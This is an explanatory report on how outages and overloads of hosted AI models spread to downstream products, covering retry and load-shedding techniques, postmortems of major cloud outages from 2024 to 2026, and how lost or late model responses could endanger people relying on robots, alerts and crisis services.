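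Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 failures that were metastable or plausibly so, including at least four of the 15 major outages at AWS in the preceding decade. Retries sustained more than half of the 21 failures. Among the incidents with a reported duration, 35% lasted between four and ten hours, and the longest lasted over three days. Companies rarely publish reports on small incidents, so a typical metastable failure may be shorter. Still, a hospital that has arranged cover for a ten-minute interruption should not assume that an overload will end as soon as the provider fixes the fault that started it.

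In more than 55% of these incidents, engineers recovered by shedding load, or rejecting some requests early so that the system can serve the rest. They often have to reject a lot of traffic. In another of Google's examples, a service that was healthy at 10,000 requests a second starts crashing at 11,000. Once only 10% of its servers are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the rest can restart and stay up. In real outages, users returning all at once can cause a further surge.

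Sometimes a service stays overloaded even after the load is reduced. Huang and colleagues traced one such failure at Twitter to garbage collection, the process by which a program clears memory it no longer needs. A test at peak load lengthened the queue, the longer queue required more memory clearing, and the clearing slowed the work and lengthened the queue again. Operators reduced the load in two steps to its level before the test, but the share of successful requests kept falling. The service recovered only after they restarted it.

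*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) argues that definitions based on overload miss some important incidents. A bug in LiteLLM, a widely used program that routes requests to model providers, may be an example, although Pandey and Singh list it without calling it metastable. LiteLLM counted the requests in progress, but when a provider failed, it did not subtract the ones that had ended. The count gradually rose to its limit, and LiteLLM then refused every new request with a 429 error, even though nothing was in progress. One user reported that the lockouts ended only when someone manually reset the counter. A product built on LiteLLM could therefore stay down long after its provider had recovered.

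Nobody can yet reliably predict which systems will have metastable failures. Bronson and colleagues described protection against unknown metastable failures as an open problem. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing formulas with simulators to predict when a service is vulnerable, and demonstrates the method on a simple example. None of the incidents that Huang and colleagues collected involved a hosted language model, so we can only infer that these models fail the same way, since they have the same queues, caches and retrying clients.

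### Deadlines, backoff and retry budgets

A deadline stops a system from working on answers that nobody can use. The client sends a time limit with its request, and each service passes on the time remaining. If a product needs an answer within five seconds and its own processing takes two, the hosted model gets three. A server that finds an expired request in its queue can discard it immediately, which breaks the loop that Brooker describes. The deadline has to cover the whole operation. OpenAI points out that a timeout on each attempt does not, since three 20-second attempts can keep a user waiting for a minute, plus the pauses between them.

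Exponential backoff makes a client wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. On its own, it would not have separated the 100 agents in the stress test, because they would all have retried after one second, then again after two more. Jitter solves this by adding a random amount to each delay. If each agent picked a random moment within the next eight seconds, the provider would receive about 12 requests a second instead of 100 at once. OpenAI advises clients to treat a provider's retry-after header as a minimum wait and add the random delay on top. Retrying sooner can be self-defeating, because failed requests also count towards the customer's rate limit.

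Backoff spreads retries out but does not cancel them, so if new users keep arriving during a long outage, their first attempts and the delayed retries still add up to more than the normal load. A retry budget limits this extra traffic. Google allows at most three attempts per request, but that limit alone could still let traffic nearly triple when a service is rejecting most requests. Each client may therefore also retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests, which keeps traffic to about 1.1 times its original level. To prevent retries from multiplying across layers, only the layer directly above the failing service retries. It then passes up an error marked as not to be retried.

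A simple retry budget treats all retries alike, so a health app that has used its 10% on failed photo captions could have no retries left when a question about chest pain fails. Netflix partly addresses this problem. According to InfoQ (2025), it reduces or stops retries while its servers are shedding load, and under heavy load it allows only high-priority ones.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is client code that temporarily stops calling a failing service and uses a substitute response instead. Normally it lets calls through and counts failures. After too many failures it "opens", and for a set period every call immediately gets the substitute. Many breakers then let a test call through and resume normal operation if it succeeds. While the breaker is open, the client doesn't waste time on calls that will probably fail, and the service has a chance to recover.

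*Compound AI System Reliability*, by Rudrendu Kumar Paul and Sourav Nandy, describes incidents that show why a circuit breaker might help. In eight of ten incidents that involved a chain of timeouts, one slow tool cut the system's output by 60% to 80% within minutes, because the software kept each unfinished job in memory while it waited. In another incident, a program without backoff retried a malformed response all weekend and ran up $2,400 in charges.

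Paul and Nandy built a test system with six components, including a document search, a language model and a program that coordinated the others. They designed 23 faults, one for each type of failure in their collection, and ran each fault 100 times with and without each of five protective measures. One measure, a circuit breaker, opened after five failures in 30 seconds and stayed open for 30 seconds. It reduced the average number of components that a failure reached, called cascade depth, from 3.8 to 0.4.

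| Measure | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Stops calls to a failing component | Cascade depth down 89% |
| Component isolation | Gives each component its own memory, connections and share of the rate limit | Affected requests down from 78% to 28% |
| Output quality gate | Checks results before passing them on | Caught 73% of silent faults |
| Semantic validator | Checks that an answer makes sense for the question | Caught 81% of errors in meaning |
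| Typed interface | Enforces data formats between components | Format and integration failures down 92% |

Systems with three or more of these measures recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for a system with only unstructured monitoring, which Paul and Nandy call a naive baseline. The study did not test how much the measures would add to retries with exponential backoff, which many teams already use. All the results come from one test system under controlled conditions, and Paul and Nandy present them as indications, not guarantees. They chose the faults from the same classification they used to design the measures, which probably favours the measures.

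Cascade depth fell enough that some benefit seems likely in other systems too, but it measures how far a failure spreads, not whether the user gets help. A crisis chat whose circuit breaker works perfectly may still show every user the same stored message. The 30-second pause also continues even if the provider recovers after one second, so a machine that needs an answer every second would miss about 30.

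The breaker's settings need to suit the product. With the study's threshold of five failures in 30 seconds, a service that sends 100 requests a second, 1% of which normally fail, would have about 30 failures every 30 seconds, and its breaker would be open most of the time. A device that calls once every ten seconds makes only three calls in that time, so it would never reach five failures. Paul and Nandy add that a breaker for AI should also monitor the quality of answers, because most of the failures they studied returned a success code.

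Google's clients use a more gradual method, adaptive throttling, in which each client rejects some of its own requests before they reach the network. The chance that it rejects a new request is

max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1))

where "requests" and "accepts" are the numbers attempted and accepted in the last two minutes, and K is usually 2. If a client attempted 1,000 requests and the server accepted 300, the client rejects about 40% of new requests itself. Some calls always get through, so the client notices quickly when the service recovers. Google warns that the method may work badly for clients that send requests only occasionally, because they have too little recent history to judge from. Many safety devices would be clients of this kind.

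### Choosing which requests to drop

The simplest way for a server to shed load is to accept requests until its queue is full and reject the rest. Google recommends short queues for steady traffic, because a long queue only delays the rejection. If a queue holds ten times as many requests as the server can process at once, and each takes 100 milliseconds to process, the last request in a full queue takes 1.1 seconds, including one second of waiting.

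Google also gives every request inside its systems one of four importance labels, from "critical plus", for requests whose failure would have serious effects that users notice, down to "sheddable", for work that can tolerate frequent failure. An overloaded server rejects the least important requests first. Any further requests to other services inherit the original request's label, so a server several steps away can still use it to decide what to reject. Mendiratta's *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix* explains how requests started by a user can take capacity from less critical traffic.

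These systems work because one company controls both the servers and most of the clients. Brooker doubts that many others can copy them, since some workloads have no clear order of importance and some businesses would dislike the resulting order. A provider of hosted models also cannot see what depends on each answer, since a request for a summary looks much the same whether it is for a nurse or a marketing team. If customers could label their own requests for free, most would presumably label all of them critical.

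Price and arrival time are easier to observe than danger, but neither shows how dangerous it would be to reject a request. Suppose a provider can serve 100 requests in the next second and 130 arrive. One is from someone in distress, writing to a crisis chat that a small charity runs on the cheapest plan. Most of the others are large companies' requests for advertising copy. If priority follows price, the provider drops the 30 cheapest requests, including the crisis message. Retrying does not help while the overload lasts, because the message is again among the cheapest. If the provider instead accepts the first 100 requests and they arrive in random order, the message has a 23% chance of being rejected.

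Serving the newest requests first can also fail someone in crisis who waits without reloading the page, because they would keep losing their place to people who reload. Google suggests this order for overloaded servers because people whose requests are old have often reloaded or given up.

Some providers already prioritize requests by customer. Microsoft's engineers gave high-priority customers their own isolated endpoints, which Ranganathan and colleagues link to fewer 429 errors and to incidents that affected fewer customers. Providers also sell priority tiers. Neither practice is unsafe in itself, and a hospital could benefit from both if it paid for priority or was classed as a high-priority customer. No injury from a dropped request appears in the accounts from Microsoft, Google or Netflix, so the harm in the crisis-chat case is plausible but, for now, undocumented.

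Developers of a downstream product can at least rank its requests, because they know what each one is for. The charity could run its live conversations in one workspace and its weekly reports in another with a low limit, and stop the reports at the first 429. It could also reserve part of its retry budget for conversations in which someone has mentioned self-harm. These steps protect the conversations from the charity's own traffic, but they do not help when the provider is overloaded, because it may then reject requests even if the charity is within its limits.

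## Postmortems of failures that spread

Some operators have published detailed accounts of outages in which one faulty component disabled seemingly unrelated services. Most of these outages began with a routine change, and several continued for hours after engineers found the cause.

### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

All of OpenAI's services failed or worked badly for up to 4 hours and 22 minutes. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* traces the problem to a new telemetry service, a program that collects measurements. Engineers had installed it to monitor their systems better, as part of an effort to improve reliability.

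OpenAI runs hundreds of clusters, which are groups of computers, called nodes, that the Kubernetes software manages as a unit. The nodes that do the work, such as running a model, form the data plane. The control plane assigns programs to nodes, and engineers use it to install or remove programs. Every request to the control plane goes through its API server.

In *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, Mauskop (2024), whose employer Render runs its own Kubernetes clusters, explains that a cluster can lose its control plane and still serve users. Engineers cannot add new software, and the cluster no longer recovers automatically from a machine failure, but the programs already running continue. OpenAI's did not, because they needed DNS, the directory that turns a service's name into a network address, and DNS in OpenAI's clusters depended on the control plane. The program that receives a user's message,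 for example, may have to use DNS to find the program that runs the model.

The telemetry service made every node send resource-intensive requests to the API server, and each request took more work to process as the cluster grew. If that work grew in proportion to the cluster's size, a cluster with ten times as many nodes would have put 100 times the load on the server, because it would have sent ten times as many requests and each would have taken ten times the work. According to Mauskop, the likely reason is that telemetry programs often look up what is running on their own node, but Kubernetes does not index its records by node, so it has to read the records for the whole cluster.

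OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and seen no problem, because only clusters above a certain size were vulnerable. Engineers had also checked how much memory and processing capacity the service would use, but not how much work it would create for the API server.

Caching then hid the fault. Each node kept temporary copies of recent DNS answers, so programs could still find each other after the control plane had failed. The copies expired over about 20 minutes, while the rollout continued.

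| Time (PST) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 p.m. | The rollout begins |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts reach engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | The first customers notice problems, and engineers identify the cause |
| 3:20 p.m. | The rollout finishes |
| 3:27 p.m. | Engineers begin moving traffic away from the failing clusters |
| 3:40 p.m. | The disruption peaks |
| 4:36 p.m. | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 p.m. | The last cluster recovers |

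Engineers knew the cause almost immediately but could not remove the telemetry service at first, because doing so required the control plane, which the service had overloaded. Once the cached DNS answers had expired, programs also had to query the DNS servers directly, which added to the load. The engineers simultaneously made clusters smaller, blocked new requests to the API servers, and gave those servers more capacity, which eventually let them delete the service. Some clusters stayed degraded afterward because many programs were downloading the files they needed at the same time.

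Mauskop disputes one detail of OpenAI's account, writing that DNS servers need the API server only when they start and can otherwise answer from memory. He has not inspected OpenAI's clusters, but he suspects that their DNS servers ran on the control plane's machines, a common default, and restarted during the overload or the repair. Render had a similar failure in January 2022 and moved its DNS servers to the data plane. When a telemetry service overwhelmed several of Render's control planes in May 2024, the programs already running kept working. Render's experience is good evidence that separating DNS servers from the control plane helps.

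Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, was one of the companies affected downstream. Its *Service Incident December 12 2024* (2024) reported that its AI agents and other generative AI features were disrupted for almost seven hours. Zendesk did not name its provider, but it described the same telemetry fault.

OpenAI promised to introduce all infrastructure configuration changes in phases, test its systems by deliberately causing faults, and give engineers emergency access to the control plane. It also promised to make the data plane less dependent on the control plane and to restart clusters faster. Zendesk promised to develop fallbacks for its generative AI features.

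### OpenAI, 10 June 2025

Six months later, a daily operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's GPU servers off from the network. According to OpenAI, the update restarted the program that manages a server's network settings, and this conflicted with other networking software on the servers. The conflict erased the servers' routes, which tell a computer where to send data.

The update ran at 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on 9 June. Errors stayed at around 5% for the first two hours, then peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API between 2 and 8 a.m., which was daytime in Europe. Engineers had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers, so they had to reinstall the software on them. The API recovered fully after almost 13 hours and the remaining services after more than 15.

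OpenAI turned off automatic daily updates on its GPU servers and promised faster recovery and regular drills. In December it had promised to introduce configuration changes in phases, but that did not prevent this outage or another one two weeks later. On 24 June, a wrong routing rule made most requests to one of the API's main chat interfaces fail for 13 minutes. In *Increased errors in the API*, OpenAI again promised staged rollouts, this time specifically for network settings.

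Zendesk (2025) reported that the June outage caused 33 hours and 10 minutes of errors and delays in applications that use OpenAI's models. Even at the worst point, OpenAI's API still answered about three quarters of requests. *The Provider Reliability Trap*, a blog post on tianpan.co, exaggerates when it claims that the outage left Zendesk's customers without any of its AI features for more than 33 hours.

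The 33-hour figure is probably too long even for the period of errors and delays. Zendesk saw improvement on the first day but kept the incident open until OpenAI confirmed that everything was normal, nearly 21 hours after the API had fully recovered. According to IsDown's *Outage in Zendesk* (2025), the entry on Zendesk's status page lasted about nine hours. Pingoru's *Reported Third Party Event* (2025) gives eight and a half hours for Kustomer, another company whose AI agents depended on OpenAI. These figures may be too low, since Zendesk posted its first notice more than seven hours after the problems began. The best estimate seems to be about half a day of unreliable service.

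Zendesk listed no remedies, on the grounds that it had not caused the outage, and did not mention the fallbacks it had promised in December.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Two days later, blank fields in a database disrupted Google Cloud services around the world. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) is a customer's copy of Google's incident report. The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each API request is authorized and within the customer's quota.

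On 29 May, Google began adding a new quota check to Service Control, one region at a time. The faulty code ran only when a particular kind of policy arrived, and none did during the rollout, so the gradual release never tested it. On 12 June, a new policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, then restarted and crashed again.

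Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had disabled the faulty code everywhere within 40. Most regions recovered quickly, but one of the largest took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. So many copies of Service Control restarted there at once that they overloaded the database they all needed. The copies did not use randomized exponential backoff, which would have spread out their requests. Google's status page had failed too, so the company did not post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, so they had no sign that anything was wrong.

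CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* lists Vertex AI, Google's platform for hosted models, among the affected products. Zendesk was affected again, including its AI agents and translation feature, according to its *Service Incident June 12th 2025 Google Cloud Outage* (2025).

*Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) describes how the outage also reached AI services at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites and APIs. Workers KV, Cloudflare's store for settings and login data, kept its central copy partly with an outside cloud provider. When that provider failed, about 90% of requests to the store failed. Workers AI, which runs hosted models, used the store to look up where to send each request, so every request to its models failed for about two and a half hours. Errors at AI Gateway, which passes requests on to other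 companies' models, peaked at 97%. A product using AI Gateway could therefore have lost access to a model whose own provider was working normally.

Cloudflare had knowingly accepted the risk of relying on a single storage provider. Its *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025) explains that the company had moved to one provider earlier that year to reduce complexity, as a temporary step while it built its own storage. After the outage, Cloudflare sped up its work to remove the dependence.

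Google promised to copy such data in stages, keep new code switched off by default, and add randomized backoff. It also promised to keep its status tools running during outages and to make Service Control fail open, so that requests could continue if a check broke.

### AWS, 20 October 2025

The AWS outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October and lasted 14 and a half hours. It started with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the database's DNS record in the Northern Virginia region became empty, so other programs could not look up its address.

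One program, the Planner, regularly writes plans that list the right addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS runs three so that the failure of one does no harm, but two of them interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
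3. The delayed Enactor finished its work and replaced the new plan with its old one, because its earlier check was out of date.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use, and all the addresses disappeared.

The automatic system could not repair the record, so at 2:25 a.m. engineers restored it by hand. DynamoDB had recovered by 2:40 a.m.

The recovery caused the rest of the outage. The system that manages AWS's physical servers needs regular contact with each one, and it had lost contact with many of them while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that its attempts expired before they finished, and each failure added work to the queue. AWS called this "congestive collapse", and it closely resembles the metastable failures described earlier. Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m.,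 they began limiting new work and restarting the system in parts, and it had reconnected to all the servers by 5:28.

Customers could then start new virtual machines, but another backlog delayed the machines' network settings. Automatic health checks tested some machines before the settings arrived, marked them as faulty, and removed working capacity from service. Engineers turned off this automatic failover at 9:36 a.m.

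AWS did not name any AI products that failed, but Zendesk's *Service Incident October 20th 2025* (2025) listed AI agents among the affected products and counted 1,308 customer reports. It attributed the disruption to failed address lookups and a shortage of computing capacity at AWS. The agents could therefore have failed even if the models behind them were working normally.

Outages at three suppliers caused Zendesk's AI features to fail at least five times between December 2024 and June 2026. Zendesk's *Service Incident June 19 2026* (2026) describes the most recent failure.

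| Date | Supplier that failed | Disruption reported by Zendesk |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12 December 2024 | OpenAI | 6 h 51 min |
| 10–11 June 2025 | OpenAI | 33 h 10 min |
| 12–13 June 2025 | Google Cloud | 8 h 12 min |
| 20 October 2025 | AWS | 16 h 52 min |
| 19 June 2026 | OpenAI | 42 min |

A second model provider might have helped in the three OpenAI outages, but probably not on 20 October, when Zendesk's own infrastructure was failing.

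AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity automatic failover can remove, test the server manager's recovery, and base throttling on queue length. Zendesk listed 21 remedies this time, including timeouts, backup options and a review of its outside suppliers' failover.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Five months after the storage failure, Cloudflare had its worst outage since 2019. The trigger was in Cloudflare's own machine-learning system for scoring how likely each request is to come from a bot. Cloudflare (2025) explained that the model reads a list of traits, called features, from a file that the company rebuilds every five minutes and sends to its whole network.

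A change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in the file that lists features for Cloudflare's bot-detection model. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200. When the file exceeded the limit, the newer version of the traffic software crashed, and visitors to customers' sites got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots would have turned many real people away.

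Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so for a while some of the files were good and others were bad. The network repeatedly recovered and failed, which made engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, also went down, and this coincidence strengthened the suspicion. Cloudflare restored most traffic about three hours after the first errors. A backlog of logins and retries then overwhelmed the customer dashboard for most of another hour.

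Some requests to models hosted on Workers AI probably also failed. Cloudflare's list of affected services omits Workers AI but includes Workers KV, which Workers AI depended on in June. A model provider that received its traffic through Cloudflare could have become unreachable too, while its own computers were working. Cloudflare did not say which customers' AI products failed.

Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks customers' input, add more switches to turn off features everywhere, and review how its traffic software handles errors. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring service, noted that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

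### Postmortems from 2026

A Microsoft 365 outage left many customers without email for almost a day. Microsoft (2026) traced it to a Windows defect in the servers that handle traffic for Exchange Online, its email service. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defect had been present since July.

Three conditions exposed the defect on 12 November: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft wrote that it would normally have coped with all three, but the defect made servers under heavy load stop responding. Their traffic automatically moved elsewhere, and *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage* (Noureen, 2026) lists automated failover among the contributing factors. Presumably, each server that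 stopped increased the load on the others.

The affected services included Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. Microsoft attributed the disruption to Exchange Online and services that depend on it, which suggests that Copilot failed because it could not reach people's email and files, not because of its models. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. The outage's length and timing fit the day of errors in Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector that month.

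Google Cloud (2026) reported that an outage in Oregon on 20 August followed planned maintenance on fibre-optic cables, which unexpectedly reduced the capacity between its data centres. Automatic rerouting did not properly move the traffic to other links. The congestion delayed basic services such as databases and access control, and retries increased the traffic further. The outage lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes and affected 27 products, including an AI platform for call centres. Google promised stricter checks before maintenance and better automatic rerouting.

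### The outages of November 2026

The Microsoft outage was one of several that week. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) gives the causes known at the time, and later reports have added detail.

| Date | Service | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft 365 | Windows defect exposed by heavy load |
| 13 November | US air traffic control | Incompatible network routers |
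| 16 November | Chase bank | Software bug |
| 17 November | Apple services | Faulty internal update |

The air traffic failure affected 17 of the 22 centres that control flights between airports, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's network, said that a recent switch from copper wire to fibre on one circuit had made the routers' incompatibility worse. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the routers then flooded the system with more messages than it could handle. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the order as a precaution. Aircraft held on the ground were in a safe state, but the order could not provide one for flights already in the air.

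Here & Now's *What's going on with all the tech outages?* (2026) reported no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by cyberattacks. Government officials also denied that they were attacks. The published causes have little in common. Mark Giles, research director at the company that owns Downdetector, said the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence".

His figures make that plausible. Downdetector normally records slightly more than one large outage a week, and it counted four that week. If large outages occurred independently at a rate of 1.1 a week, about one week a year would have four or more. A week with more than four would occur only about once every three or four years, but the past year had two. Large outages therefore seem to cluster somewhat, perhaps because of seasonal demand.

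The outages may also be linked indirectly through AI. Senator Mark Warner blamed organizations for rushing to patch software flaws, which AI tools now find faster than companies can fix them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency had an outage in the same period, which the director of national intelligence attributed to such patching. The published explanations for the four outages in the table do not mention security patches, and they place the origin of each outage outside services that run hosted models.

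### Recurring patterns

Four problems recur in these reports: changes that reach everything at once, hidden dependencies, recovery tools that share the fault, and surges on restart.

| Outage | What spread quickly | Dependency that made it worse | Obstacle to recovery | Surge on restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | Telemetry service | DNS needed the control plane | Engineers locked out | Programs downloading files |
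| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Blank policy fields | API requests needed Service Control | Status page down | Service Control reading its database |
| AWS, October 2025 | Empty DNS record, in one region | Server manager needed DynamoDB | Internal tools broken | Reconnecting to servers |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized feature file | Web traffic needed the bot scorer | Fault came and went | Logins and retries |

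A staged rollout helps only if each stage lasts long enough for faults to appear. OpenAI updated all its clusters in 29 minutes, but cached DNS answers could hide the damage for 20 minutes. If it had waited half an hour after the first large cluster, it would probably have seen the failure there and stopped. Operators need to stage data as well as code. Google released its new code region by region, but the data with blank fields that made the code crash reached every region within seconds. A company that sends new instructions to a fleet of robots could make the same mistake, even if it tests every software update carefully.

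Operators often discover a dependency only when it fails. On 9 July 2025, OpenAI released faulty code to a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* explains that the cluster turned out to be managing some of the models that customers were using. After the AWS outage, Zendesk had to investigate why customers outside the affected regions also had problems. Developers of a downstream product can find some of these dependencies in advance by blocking one supplier at a time in a test system and seeing what stops working.

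Emergency tools need the same test, because an outage can disable them too. Cloudflare's emergency override for disconnecting its WARP security software depended on Workers KV, so it was unavailable in June 2025. AWS had to repair internal tools before it could continue its recovery, and its customers could not open support cases for almost three hours. One of Zendesk's remedies was to keep its guides for on-call engineers accessible during every incident. A hospital that stores its outage procedures with the same cloud company as its AI tools could lose both at once.

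Fixing the original fault may not end an outage, because surges on restart can prolong it. AWS repaired its DNS record after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption continued for almost 12 more hours, or 82% of its total length. A product's fallback therefore has to last through the recovery too. Its developers can also help reduce these surges by adding jitter to devices' reconnection times.

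Automatic failover is less consistent. It removed healthy capacity at AWS and contributed to the Microsoft outage, and Google's rerouting in Oregon did not work properly when it was needed. Companies rarely write reports about the times failover works, so these cases do not show that it is harmful overall.

### What operators choose to publish

The same selection effect applies to all the patterns above. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an issue has broad and significant customer impact and meets further conditions, such as the failure of a significant share of a service's infrastructure. A rollout that engineers stop at the first cluster would not qualify, so outsiders cannot calculate how often staged rollouts succeed. Render's account of a telemetry fault that did little damage in May 2024 is useful partly because such accounts are rare.

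Operators also choose what to say about cause and blame. L3Harris attributed the air traffic failure to incompatible routers and asked the manufacturer, which it did not name, for a software change. Outsiders can rarely check such explanations. Mauskop could question OpenAI's account of DNS because he had dealt with a similar failure, but even he had to guess how OpenAI had arranged its servers.

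The reports are most reliable on timing and mechanism, where operators have detailed records, and least informative about harm. OpenAI, Google, AWS and Cloudflare all gave recovery times, and OpenAI and Cloudflare also gave some error rates, but none traced what happened to the people waiting for answers. None of their reports describes an injury, but this is weak evidence that nobody was hurt, because providers usually cannot tell what a failed request was for.

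## How a lost or late response leads to harm

A failed call to a hosted model harms people only through the product that needed the answer. The product may act too late or not at all, leave a task half finished, or hand its work back to people who cannot keep up with it. In two of the best-documented cases, robotaxis lost contact with the company operating them or had to wait for its staff. Neither case is known to have involved a hosted model.

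### Actions that never happen

Some products act only when they receive a signal from the model, so an outage looks the same as having nothing to report. Suppose a care home sends camera images to a hosted model, which alerts the staff if a resident falls. If the provider goes down at 2 a.m., the staff get no alerts, just as on a quiet night. A resident who falls may lie on the floor until the morning round. A small device in the building could prevent this by sounding an alarm whenever a minute passes without a valid response from the model.

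When a response to a moving machine is lost or late, the machine may fail to take the action that would have made it safe. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites local reports that some passengers spent nearly two hours inside. For *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) spoke to a man whose taxi had stopped on an elevated ring road. Customer service did not answer his calls. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, although videos online showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped taxis from behind.

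Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the taxis had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states the lost connection as fact and adds that it triggered a "minimum-risk" routine, which stopped the taxis where they were. If that is right, the taxis did what their designers intended, but a traffic lane was not a safe place to stop. Zhu said they should have pulled over.

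The Chinese government reacted strongly for an incident without reported injuries. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported that the government had stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles. Permits had resumed by July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026), and Baidu's taxis returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August. A draft national standard would require a self-driving system that loses its connection to handle the situation with its onboard software, without remote helpers.

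### Actions that come too late

A robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, travels 1.2 metres while it waits 0.8 seconds for an answer. It then needs room to brake, so the full distance before it stops is

d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay and a is the rate at which it slows down. If a is 1.5 metres per second squared, braking takes another 0.75 metres and the robot stops after 1.95 metres. A person walking towards it at the same speed would cover 2.7 metres in that time, so the two would collide unless they started at least 4.65 metres apart.

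The formula can also give a deadline. The last column of the table shows the longest delay that still lets the robot stop before it hits a stationary obstacle three metres ahead.

| Speed | Distance covered in 0.8 s | Braking distance | Longest safe delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.4 m | 0.08 m | 5.8 s |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m | 0.33 m | 2.7 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.2 m | 0.75 m | 1.5 s |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.6 m | 1.33 m | 0.83 s |

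For a robot moving at 2 metres per second, a delay of 0.8 seconds uses up nearly all the available time. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot can wait seven times as long. A robot could therefore slow down when answers start to arrive late, and stop if the delays grow longer.

Even a small share of late answers can mean many late answers. If a robot queries a remote model once a second and 1% of the answers miss its deadline, about 36 are late every hour.

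A late answer can be more dangerous than no answer if the robot treats it as current. An answer such as "The path is clear" describes the scene when the camera took the picture, and someone may have stepped into the path since. Each answer should therefore include the time its image was taken, so that the robot can discard answers that are too old.

Faster vehicles cover more ground during the same delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between the company's robotaxis and remote employees helping them from the United States, and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 4 metres during a round trip to an American helper and 6.7 metres during one to a helper abroad, not counting the time the person needs to think. Waymo's helpers only give advice, which the car's software can reject, so the delay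 matters less than it would if they controlled the car. A 2026 investigation of seven driverless-vehicle operators by the Office of Senator Markey found that the delays varied and that each company seemed to be deciding for itself how much delay was unsafe.

### Keeping a controller on the robot

Researchers have begun to train robots to cope with slow responses. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) presents CloudEdgeVLA, which divides control between a large model in the cloud and a small controller on or near the robot. The controller never waits for the cloud and instead combines the large model's latest available output, which may be out of date, with the current image from the robot's camera. During training, the researchers paired old cloud output with current images so that the controller learned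 to use both.

The system still completed most of its tasks when delays ranged up to 40 control steps, twice the longest delay in its training. For a robot taking 20 steps a second, 40 steps would last two seconds, in which it would travel three metres at 1.5 metres per second. The researchers also ran a small pilot on a real robot to check feasibility. These results are encouraging for availability, but a high success rate does not show that the failures were harmless. A robot that completes 95% of its tasks could still hit someone in the other 5%. An outage also differs from a delay because the cloud output keeps getting older until it is useless.

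To stay safe when a response is lost or late, a system needs a part that works without any remote output. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a design in which a program on the robot proposes several possible movements. A large predictive model, which may run on a nearby server, forecasts the results of each movement and ranks the options. A "shield" on the robot then rejects any movement that breaks its safety limits, and a separate controller can bring the robot to a safe stop. If the ranking is too old or the connection fails, the robot carries on with only the proposals and the shield. Because the server only helps the robot choose among movements, its failure should make the robot less capable but not less safe.

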